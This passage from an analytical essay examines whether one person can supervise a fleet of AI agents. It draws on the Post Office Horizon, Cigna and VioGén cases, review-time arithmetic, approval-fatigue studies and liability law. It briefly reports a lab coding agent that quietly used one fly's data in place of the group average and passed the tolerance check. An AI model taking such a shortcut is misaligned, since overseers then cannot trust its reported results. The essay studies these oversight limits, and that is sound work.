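Another patient dropped out in August 2026, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The patients in the California case sued only Cigna's companies, although the denial letters carry individual doctors' names.

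### The sub-postmasters and Horizon

A sub-postmaster runs a local post office branch under contract. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. At the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and signed a statement of the branch's accounts. If the branch had less money than Horizon calculated it should, the sub-postmaster had to make up the difference.

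Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. Before the branch could move on to the next trading period, the sub-postmaster had to pay the shortfall at once or accept it as a debt to settle later. They could then ring a helpline. Some people who couldn't find the missing money or afford to replace it signed accounts they knew didn't balance. The Post Office then prosecuted many of them for false accounting, and others for theft or fraud. Courts convicted more than 900 people, most in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

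The standard contract made sub-postmasters liable only for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", but the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and more than 500 others sued the Post Office in the High Court. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that, under that contract, the Post Office had to prove the sub-postmaster was at fault. In December 2019 he ruled that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

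The Post Office settled for £57.75 million just before the second judgment. Legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving the 555 claimants about £20,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament then took the very unusual step of quashing hundreds more with a single law, the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covered the human cost and compensation, and left the question of blame for later. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also heard evidence that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The government has paid more than £1 billion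 of public money in compensation.

Of the people in these cases, the sub-postmasters best fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because they lost their reputations while people continued to trust the software for two decades.

### How much the seconds tell us

Where the record gives a rate of signing, we can work out how long each signature could have taken. The daily figures below assume eight hours of uninterrupted signing, so the real times must have been shorter.

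| Signer | Rate in the record | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Ally team leader | 400 affidavits a day | 72 seconds |
| Wells Fargo signers, at most | 600 documents a day | 48 seconds |
| Bank of America notaries, target | 75 to 80 documents an hour | 45 to 48 seconds |
| Wells Fargo notaries, at most | 1,000 documents a day | 29 seconds |
| Wells Fargo signers following the 2008 email | 100 affidavits in 30 minutes | 18 seconds |
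| Cigna doctors, average in internal records | more than 300,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds |
| Cigna doctors, by a former doctor's account | 50 denials in 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

These numbers are useful because they limit how much checking could have taken place. Even a conscientious person can't open a loan file, check the payments and read an affidavit in 18 seconds. An outsider can establish this from a spreadsheet without interviewing anyone. The wholesale employee with twenty agents had seven and a half seconds for each item, which is less than the bank employees had and more than the Cigna doctors had.

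But spending longer on a document does not prove that someone checked it. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a Bank of America manager who spent two to three minutes on each document, reading the first paragraph and then looking for the place to sign. The sub-postmasters would have passed any test based on time, since they signed only about once a month and could spend all night going over the figures. But they did not have access to the data that would have shown the error.

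A short review time can also be fine when the check is narrow, as Cigna argues. So the relevant comparison is with the time a proper check of that item takes. This comparison is also the starting point for calculating coverage, the share of consequential actions that a supervisor properly reviews.

### Why the blame went to different people

Blame did not depend mainly on what the signers knew. Sub-postmasters went to prison and most of the bank employees did not, even though the bank employees had knowingly and falsely sworn that they had personal knowledge of debts they had never looked at. Some sub-postmasters also signed accounts they knew to be false, but they did so because they could not explain a loss that often didn't exist.

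Much of the difference comes from who had suffered the loss. Borrowers and patients had no particular quarrel with a clerk or doctor they had never met, and a clerk could hardly have compensated them. They and the authorities pursued the company instead, and no bank could have prosecuted its own signers for obeying its instructions. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office believed it was the victim. It investigated the losses, decided whom to prosecute and, with Fujitsu, held the records that might have cleared the accused.

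Control of the records mattered almost as much. The American auditors had trouble even though they could issue subpoenas. Wells Fargo at first gave them a list of 14 signers and notaries but let them interview only five, explaining that the others had reported questionable practices to its lawyers. The auditors eventually spoke to 33 people. The patients had no such powers, and at least one first learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, which relied on leaked documents. A sub-postmaster in a criminal trial was even worse off, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

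Bargaining power followed a similar pattern. The banks faced the federal government and nearly every state at once. Cigna faces patients whose bills were typically a few hundred dollars, too little to sue over individually, so the fight over class certification matters a great deal. The sub-postmasters faced the Post Office one at a time for years, and many believed they were the only ones with a problem.

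Finally, only the sub-postmasters had, in practice, guaranteed the system's output with their own money. Unlike a bank signer who vouched for a wrong figure, a sub-postmaster owed the difference, or at least the Post Office insisted so, and each signed statement then looked like an admission that the debt was real. As long as the sub-postmasters paid, the errors cost the Post Office nothing. This condition is the most dangerous because it gives the organisation a reason not to look for faults in the software.

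### What carries over to agents

The comparison suggests that, for a named supervisor, losses to her own employer may be more dangerous than losses to customers. If the wholesale company's agents merge two customers' accounts, the customers will complain to the company, which then has to answer for how it ran the agents. But if the agents overpay suppliers for six months, the company is the victim, it owns the logs, and its form names her as the person responsible. Her position would be a lot like a sub-postmaster's, though she would normally risk her job, not her savings, since few employees promise to cover their employer's losses. A freelancer hired to run agents for a client could easily sign a contract that includes such a promise.

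A supervisor of AI agents who can't keep up can do what the mid-level manager at Wells Fargo did and check everything properly for a few days while recording the backlog. It didn't work for her, but it gave the auditors strong evidence that upper management knew. Unwritten complaints are much easier to forget. A Bank of America manager testified that she did not recall the concerns that two employees said they had raised.

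The PxDx ruling is less applicable to the supervision of AI agents than it may seem. The judge could hold Cigna to its own promise and to a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals. No similar promise or law requires a human to decide which customer records are duplicates, so a wholesale company that lets its supervisor click through approvals may not be breaking any promise. Lawyers are among the professionals in a different position, because courts can sanction them personally for filing AI work they haven't checked.

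Affidavits and PxDx claims were very repetitive, so a signer who honestly checked a few hundred would have learned a good deal about the rest. Agents do many different things, and a sample of corrected invoices is little help in predicting what an agent will do to a database. Borrowers also had time to contest a foreclosure before the judge ruled, and patients could appeal a denial, but an agent may have deleted the records before anyone sees a form to sign.

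The supervisor of a fleet should be better off than the sub-postmasters were in one respect. They took nearly twenty years to persuade a court that Horizon could be wrong, whereas hardly anyone would believe a company that claimed its AI agents never make mistakes. But her employer can also use the fact that agents are known to make mistakes against her, by saying that it appointed her to catch them.

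## Testing whether one person can control the fleet

Before an employer makes someone answerable for its agents' mistakes, both sides should find out whether she can catch them. The wholesale company could do this in about a week, before its employee signs anything. It would check what she can know, see, change and stop, work out how many of the agents' actions she has time to review, and plant errors to see how many she catches. The EU AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and authority, but the test is worth running on any fleet.

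### The four conditions

In their July 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. A supervisor must know what the agents can do and how they tend to fail. She must be able to observe and understand their intermediate steps as well as their finished work. She needs control, such as the power to limit which data an agent can reach or to forbid certain actions. And she must be able to intervene before a small error grows or becomes permanent.

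Timely intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh observed that builders still put most of their effort into ways to intervene, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a readable account of what an agent has done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough influence over the system to do so. A supervisor who meets only three of the four conditions may therefore have no control.

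Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who were testing coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The lab's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the allowed margin, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

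Another error was even harder to see. Agents sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If an agent doesn't correct for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program still runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible.

The team did have some quick checks. The lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks, so he could see at a glance if something had gone badly wrong earlier in the analysis. Thinking of this check requires knowing how flies walk. We can't infer from one lab how often agents make such errors, but these were experts checking tasks they had written themselves, and they didn't have twenty agents running at once.

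Adding agents weakens some of the four conditions more than others. The knowledge condition is still fairly easy to meet if the agents are copies doing the same job, since the supervisor only has to learn one set of typical failures. It's harder when some agents answer suppliers, others correct invoices and others maintain a database. To test her knowledge, the company can give the supervisor ten past tasks and ask which records each agent could have changed and where it was most likely to go wrong. If she has to look up whether an agent can delete records, she isn't ready to answer for it.

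Observation suffers sooner, because the supervisor's attention doesn't grow with the fleet. Reading the finished work isn't enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, points out that actions such as running commands or reading secrets may never show up in the code an agent hands over. A fair test is to give the supervisor the complete records of a day when something went wrong, without telling her what, and time how long she takes to find it.

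Control depends less on the number of agents than on whether they share data, because one setting can bind all of them. If one agent mistakenly merges two customers' records, another can follow its instructions and still bill the wrong firm. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and nobody can think through how each pair might interfere. The company can at least use a test copy of the system to check whether the employee who answers for the fleet can remove the agents' permission to delete records. If she has to call the IT department first, the IT department has that control.

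To test whether the employee can intervene in time, the company needs to run drills. Someone starts a harmless deletion in the test copy at a random moment, while the employee is busy with another agent, and measures how long she takes to stop it. If the deletion finishes in two seconds and she needs four minutes, practice won't help. That kind of action has to wait for approval, or the agents shouldn't be able to take it.

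### The arithmetic for twenty agents

A supervisor who meets all four conditions for one agent may not have time to meet them for twenty. The figures in this example are illustrative, and a company can replace them with its own after watching its agents for a week.

Each agent takes 30 consequential actions a day, or 600 across the fleet. A proper review takes three minutes, long enough to open two customer accounts, compare them and decide whether they belong to the same firm. Reviewing all 600 would take 30 hours. The employee has other work and can spend five hours a day on reviews, so she can cover 100 actions, one sixth of the total.

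She could look at all 600 if she spent 30 seconds on each, about as long as the busiest Wells Fargo notaries had, but she wouldn't be reviewing them properly.

She will also miss some errors in the actions she does review. If she picks actions at random and catches 70 per cent of the errors in them, the share of all errors that she stops is:

share stopped = (minutes available ÷ minutes needed) × catch rate = (300 ÷ 1,800) × 0.7 ≈ 12 per cent

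If 1 per cent of actions are wrong, the fleet makes six errors a day. On average she stops 0.7 of them and 5.3 get through. Five of those 5.3 are in actions she never opened. If the company blames her for those five, it is blaming her for errors that even a flawless reviewer would let through because of the size of the fleet.

With 100 reviews a day, she can check everything three agents do (100 ÷ 30 is 3.3). The table shows how the result changes with fleet size and with a filter, which is a set of rules or another AI system that selects the actions most likely to be wrong.

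| Fleet | Actions reviewed a day | Errors a day | Share stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 90 of 90 | 0.9 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 20 agents | 100 of 600 | 6 | 12% | 5.3 |
| 40 agents | 100 of 1,200 | 12 | 6% | 11.3 |
| 20 agents with a filter | 80 of 600 | 6 | 53% | 2.9 |

In the last row, the filter picks 80 actions that contain 75 per cent of the errors. The employee reviews them in four hours and stops 70 per cent of those errors, or about 53 per cent of all errors. Her coverage goes down, but she stops more than four times as many errors as without the filter. Coverage is therefore a poor target once a fleet has a filter, although it is a good warning sign when there is none.

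The filter can achieve this only if an action it picks is about twenty times as likely to be wrong as one it leaves out. Using the filter also changes who should answer for some errors. About half of the 2.9 errors that still get through never reach the employee, and whoever chose and adjusted the filter is in a better position to answer for those than she is.

Developers who use coding agents already have filters of this kind. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers hand over more of the reviewing to agents than any other part of supervision, but still judge some points themselves. One developer has models from several companies check each other's work, because each model misses different things. Another runs separate checks for security and data loss, for missing tests and for needless complexity, because a single review of everything produced generic advice. These examples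 show that such filters are practical, but they don't show that the filters find 75 per cent of the errors.

The company could also reduce the number of actions that need review. Suppose it removes the agents' permission to merge and delete records, which cuts consequential actions from 30 a day per agent to five. Twenty agents would then produce 100 a day, and the employee could review every one. This is the kind of advance control that Baum and colleagues have in mind, and in this example it does more than the filter. But only someone with authority over permissions can exercise it.

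The arithmetic overstates the employee's control in at least two ways. First, it assumes that every action she reviews waits for her. If the agents don't wait, she discovers the errors only afterwards and can't reverse some of them. In the twenty-agent fleet, a consequential action takes place every 48 seconds on average, so three or four happen during each review. Second, it assumes a steady flow of work. Even with three agents, she is busy for 270 of her 300 minutes, and if 20 actions arrive at once, the last will wait about an hour.

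### The same limit in robot supervision

Researchers who wanted one person to operate several robots ran into the same problem. They called the number of robots a person can effectively operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, in its simplest form, is how long the person then needs to attend to the robot.

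fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works unattended, the person can attend to others, and the "plus one" is the robot she has just left. In the wholesale example, each agent takes 30 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes. Reviewing an action takes three minutes and leaves 13 of neglect time, so fan-out is 13 ÷ 3 + 1, or 5.3 agents, if the employee reviews all day. She has only five of the eight hours for review, which lowers the number to 3.3, the same as before.

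The two calculations agree because both divide the same minutes by the same three-minute review, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. It does mean that what robot researchers learned about the formula also applies here. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes the formula as an upper bound for independent, identical vehicles, and agents that share a customer database are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If switching between agents stretched a review from three minutes to four, the employee could do only 75 reviews a day, enough for two and a half agents. Later experiments found that the usual formulas overestimate how many robots people manage in practice.

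A more serious limitation is that fan-out measures workload, not error detection. Neglect time ends when a robot's performance visibly drops, but performance can look fine while the robot is going wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that speeds toward its target while driving into a dead end. An agent that steadily merges the wrong accounts also looks effective. An agent that never stopped to ask a question would have a very long neglect time, and the formula would justify a larger fleet. A company can use fan-out to rule out a fleet that is too big, but shouldn't use it to approve a fleet.

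There is some evidence that with AI agents, too, reducing a person's workload does not necessarily give them more control. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for people who run several coding agents side by side. The 16 participants completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them, but their control did not measurably improve. Some felt they knew the code less well once the tool did the tracking for them. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a small gain in control, though it was large enough to detect the increase in completed tasks.

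### How much the supervisor changes the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much of what finally happens is due to the person and how much to the machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for an event we can predict with certainty. For a system that recommends and a person who decides, their formula is:

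human responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. In the general version, Y also includes the information the machine collected and its analysis. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the action before we know Y, and H(Z|Y) is our uncertainty once we know it. The person's score is zero if the recommendation always determines the action, and one, or 100 per cent, if the action is unrelated to the recommendation. "Responsibility" here means an average causal share over many decisions, so the score can't establish who was at fault for one of them.

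Suppose software recommends approving half of all refunds and refusing the other half, so H(Z) is one bit. If a supervisor agrees with 98 per cent of the recommendations of each kind, the remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, and her score is 14 per cent. If she agrees with 95 per cent of each kind, her score is about 29 per cent.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system in which the machine classifies possible targets and a person always has full authority to overrule it. When the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, a rational person relies on it so heavily that her share falls below 20 per cent, unless she and the designers weigh the possible outcomes very differently. To have a larger share, she needs something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information. For the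 wholesale employee, that might be a phone call to the customer.

The measure is misleading if the overrides are random. It assumes the system has no internal noise, so it attributes every departure from the recommendation to the person. Someone who reverses a random 5 per cent of cases scores 29 per cent, the same as someone who reverses the 5 per cent where the recommendation is wrong. Someone who decides every case by coin toss scores 100 per cent.

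This measure also fails for many AI agents, because an agent that asks for permission usually makes only one recommendation, to go ahead. A recommendation that never varies gives no information about the person's decision, so H(Z|Y) equals H(Z), and anyone who rejects even one request in a thousand scores 100 per cent. The measure is more useful where a system recommends both approvals and refusals. Even there, a low score doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful supervisor of excellent agents will rightly agree with them almost every time.

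### Approval rates and fatigue

Douer and Meyer also assume that the person's behaviour stays the same over time. Data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it doesn't.

The best test of the 70 per cent catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports how people supervise the AI company's coding agent. Users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer of the wholesale fleet would approve 99 per cent. But Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more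 requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was arguing for an automatic filter to replace most of these requests. The filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own company's records. But the planted command was obviously dangerous, and a mistaken merger of two similar customers' records is harder to spot.

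Clicking through a permission request is also different from a three-minute review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits before starting work, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider. A catch rate of 70 per cent therefore seems possible for a small number of serious reviews, but it looks very optimistic for 100 a day. If the wholesale employee's catch rate were 13.6 per cent, she would stop about 2 per cent of the fleet's errors, or roughly one every seven working days. With the filter she would stop 10 per cent, slightly less than a careful reviewer stops without one.

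The 89 per cent figure makes it more believable that a filter could find 75 per cent of the errors, at least for plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on themselves.

Fatigue can also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. They also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approvals rose most tended to reduce their comments most.

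Approvals may instead have risen because the agents got better, as all of them received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. But they found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience more than with the calendar date, that the proposals didn't get smaller, and that approval of human code in the same projects fell over the same months. They think the drop in comments fits fatigue better than justified trust. That seems plausible but not certain, since someone with good reason to trust an agent would also write fewer comments. "Rubber-stamping" would be too strong a word, since the reviewers still withheld approval more often than not.

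The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's work to 13.5 hours in the second half, perhaps because reviewers had built up a backlog. Delay does little harm when work has no effect until someone accepts it, as with proposed code.

None of these studies measured how many errors one person catches while supervising twenty agents. The evidence on people who run several at once is mostly anecdotal. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He lets the filter approve the individual actions, so it is a coincidence that his number is close to the 3.3 agents in the example. When the work affects other teams, he reviews the actions himself. Others may relax their checks for all their work as they gain confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents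 are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom.

### VioGén and the 95 per cent

The best-known agreement rate comes from the Spanish police. Since 2007 they have used a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. An officer goes through a questionnaire with the woman, and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which helps decide how much protection she receives. Officers could raise the level if they thought it was too low. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

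The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who reported her former partner in January 2025. The algorithm's "medium" rating gave the police 30 days to follow up, while a "high" rating would have given them a week. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and the police arrested her former partner.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, concludes from the 95 per cent figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. It adds that nobody can say clearly who is responsible for the resulting level of protection, and cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload rises. Such an officer could easily become a moral crumple zone. But Eticas had no access to the interior ministry's data, and the audit at one point misstates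 95 per cent of scores as 95 per cent of officers.

The figure is weaker evidence than people take it to be. It may describe officers who accept whatever the screen shows, or officers who check carefully and find that the software is usually right. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is disturbing, but the review covered only cases that ended in a killing. A ministry researcher estimates in AlgorithmWatch's article that about one in ten thousand women who report abuse is later killed, and even a careful officer would fail to predict many events that rare.

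To judge the officers, we would need to compare what happened to the women whose scores they raised with what happened to similar women whose scores they left alone. A criminologist at the University of Seville told the BBC that nobody has studied how the police use the tool. The 2014 figure is also out of date, because Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the interior ministry in charge of security, introduced a new protocol and a new version of the software from 30 June 2025. We also can't use the 29 per cent from the refund example, because VioGén had five risk levels and officers could apparently only move a score up.

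### Planting errors

A company that appoints a supervisor can avoid this uncertainty by planting errors among the actions she reviews and counting how many she finds. It could hide twenty wrong actions in a normal week's reviews, using a test copy of the system where they can do no damage. They should be errors that would hurt the business, such as a merger of two firms with similar names or a supplier's invoice with a changed bank account. Some should come late in the day. The supervisor should know that the company will test her, but not when, and she should have her usual amount of other work.

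The company also has to count the correct actions she refuses, since someone who refuses everything would catch all twenty errors. If she finds 14, her catch rate is 70 per cent, and the company can use that in the calculation instead of a guess. Twenty errors is a small sample, though. Someone who catches only half of errors on average would still find 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time, so a result near the pass mark calls for a second round.

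She should take the test with the whole fleet running. If she finds 14 of the 20 errors while supervising three agents, the company still knows very little about how she would do with twenty agents. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds agents, changes their permissions or replaces the model behind them. It should also repeat the test every few months when the fleet stays the same, because her attention may have changed.

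## What the named supervisor risks in law

An employee who supervises AI agents is more likely to lose her job over their mistakes than to pay damages or face a criminal charge. No court seems to have ruled yet on a person who answered for many agents at once. A court would probably start with the well-developed law on careless employees, company officers, bank managers, and lawyers who sign without reading.

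The table lists the main ways the named supervisor can face legal consequences for a failure. The rules are settled in the countries where they apply, but any account of how courts would apply them to one person supervising twenty agents is a prediction.

| Route | What someone has to show about the supervisor | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for compensation | She had a duty to protect the injured person and was careless | Her employer or its insurer |
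| Criminal charge | Usually knowledge or serious carelessness; for some US safety offences, only the authority to prevent the violation | The person convicted |
| UK financial regulation | She was a senior manager and did not take reasonable steps | The manager, on top of the bank's own fine |
| Professional discipline | She signed without checking | The professional, sometimes with the firm |
| Dismissal | In most of the US, nothing; in the UK, that the employer reasonably believed she was at fault | She loses her salary |

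### Claims for compensation

If an employee carelessly causes harm at work, the injured person can usually make the employer pay without proving that the employer did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The injured person can also sue the employee, but rarely does, because the employer has the money and the insurance.

This rule doesn't fit AI agents neatly, because it passes on the fault of a person. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency, the common-law rules about people who act on someone else's behalf. The standard American definition of agency requires both sides to consent, which software can't do. Kolt still finds these rules useful for identifying problems with delegating to AI, such as an agent having too much discretion or information its user lacks. But the usual remedies may fail, because it is hard to monitor agents that act so fast,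 on such a scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

By this analogy, the agents act for the wholesale company, and the employee is more like a foreman. Under the common law, a foreman is liable for his own carelessness in choosing or supervising workers, but not for everything they do wrong. In Stone v Cartwright (1795), for example, an English court refused to make the manager of a coal mine pay for damage done by miners he had hired for the owner. If courts treat a supervisor of AI agents the same way, which seems likely but is still a guess, a customer who sues her will have to show what she did wrong herself.

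The best-known ruling on a company's AI tool didn't involve an employee. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but most courts would probably agree that a company is responsible for its chatbot.

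California has put a similar idea into a statute, AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly at fault. A builder sued over lost records therefore can no longer blame the agent but can still blame the supervisor who approved the deletion. Her employer gains less from blaming her, because it normally has to pay for harm caused by her carelessness anyway.

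To win against the supervisor personally, a customer would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care, that she was less careful than a reasonable person in her job, and that this caused the loss, but not that she knew about the error. The duty is often the hardest to prove, since English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between people who have no contract with each other. In Williams v Natural Life Health Foods (1998), the House of Lords held that a company director did not owe damages to customers who lost money on his company's bad forecasts, because he had never personally taken on responsibility towards them. A firm whose account the agents merged has probably never heard of the wholesale employee who supervises them. If her agents drove forklifts and one injured somebody, the duty would be much easier to establish.

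The number of agents matters most in deciding whether she was careful. If she has time to review only 100 of 600 actions a day, she can argue that nobody in her job would have seen the bad merge. The customer's lawyer can reply that a careful person would not have let twenty agents run with so little review. That is a good reply if she chose the number or could have reduced it, but if the company chose it, the company was careless. Inexperience would not help her much in England, where courts judge a junior doctor by the standard of the post, not by the doctor's experience.

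An employer that has paid the customer may try to recover the money from the employee, which English law allows. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name and won. After an outcry, insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. California instead requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. Freelancers generally have neither protection, so they depend on their contract and their own insurance.

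### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury had to decide how to divide fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made his car. George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida in April 2019 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

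Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee had already settled a separate case, so he was not a defendant and the verdict did not require him to pay anything more. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the full compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes 33 per cent of each, or about $42.6 million in total, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Each percentage point of fault shifted from the maker to the driver therefore saves the maker $1.29 million in compensation. A builder of AI agents would have the same incentive to emphasise a supervisor's mistakes.

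According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But the car had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, and had not warned him of them. Tesla's manual said that the steering function was for highways, yet Tesla let drivers activate it on a two-lane country road.

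Tesla also had a record of how McGee used the system. In the three months he owned the car, he got 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently pulled over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already got one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

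These records are the part of the case most relevant to agents. A log with hundreds of four-second approvals is evidence that a supervisor was careless. But if her employer or the builder received the log every week and let her carry on, it is also evidence against them.

Fortune (2025) reports that the judge threw out the claim of defective manufacturing before the Tesla trial, so the dispute was about Tesla's design and warnings. A builder of AI agents could similarly lose a case over agents that worked exactly as designed.

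Tesla may still win on appeal. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups backed the appeal in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reckless driver caused the crash, that no 2019 car could have prevented it, and that makers don't have to design foolproof products. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. As of early December 2026, the appeal appears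 to be open.

If the appeal court accepts that a maker isn't responsible for obvious misuse, agent builders will cite the ruling whenever a supervisor has ignored a warning. A decision that only reduces the punitive damages would matter much less to the supervisor.

### Criminal charges

Most serious crimes require proof that the accused knew what they were doing or were at least extremely careless. Prosecutors accused Vasquez, the driver in the Uber case, of extreme carelessness. An employee whose agents lose customer records is very unlikely to be prosecuted unless she joins in a fraud or hides what happened.

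The risk is greater where people can die, and overwork is not always a defence. In 2011 a junior doctor in Leicester, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, was covering for an absent colleague while the hospital's computer system was down. A six-year-old boy died of sepsis after several mistakes in his care. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence. Her conviction stood, but the Court of Appeal later overturned the decision to strike her off the medical register, because the tribunal that first heard her case had been entitled to consider the hospital's failings.

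Under some American safety laws, a person can be convicted without having known of the violation or been seriously careless. The Supreme Court explained this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and again in March 1972. Park had left sanitation to what he called "dependable subordinates", and one of them had told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Park said he did not think he could have done anything more constructive.

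But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written to Park in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation in both places. The jury convicted him on five counts, and he had to pay $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that prosecutors have to show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They don't have to show that he took part in the violation or knew about it, but his job title alone is not enough to convict him.

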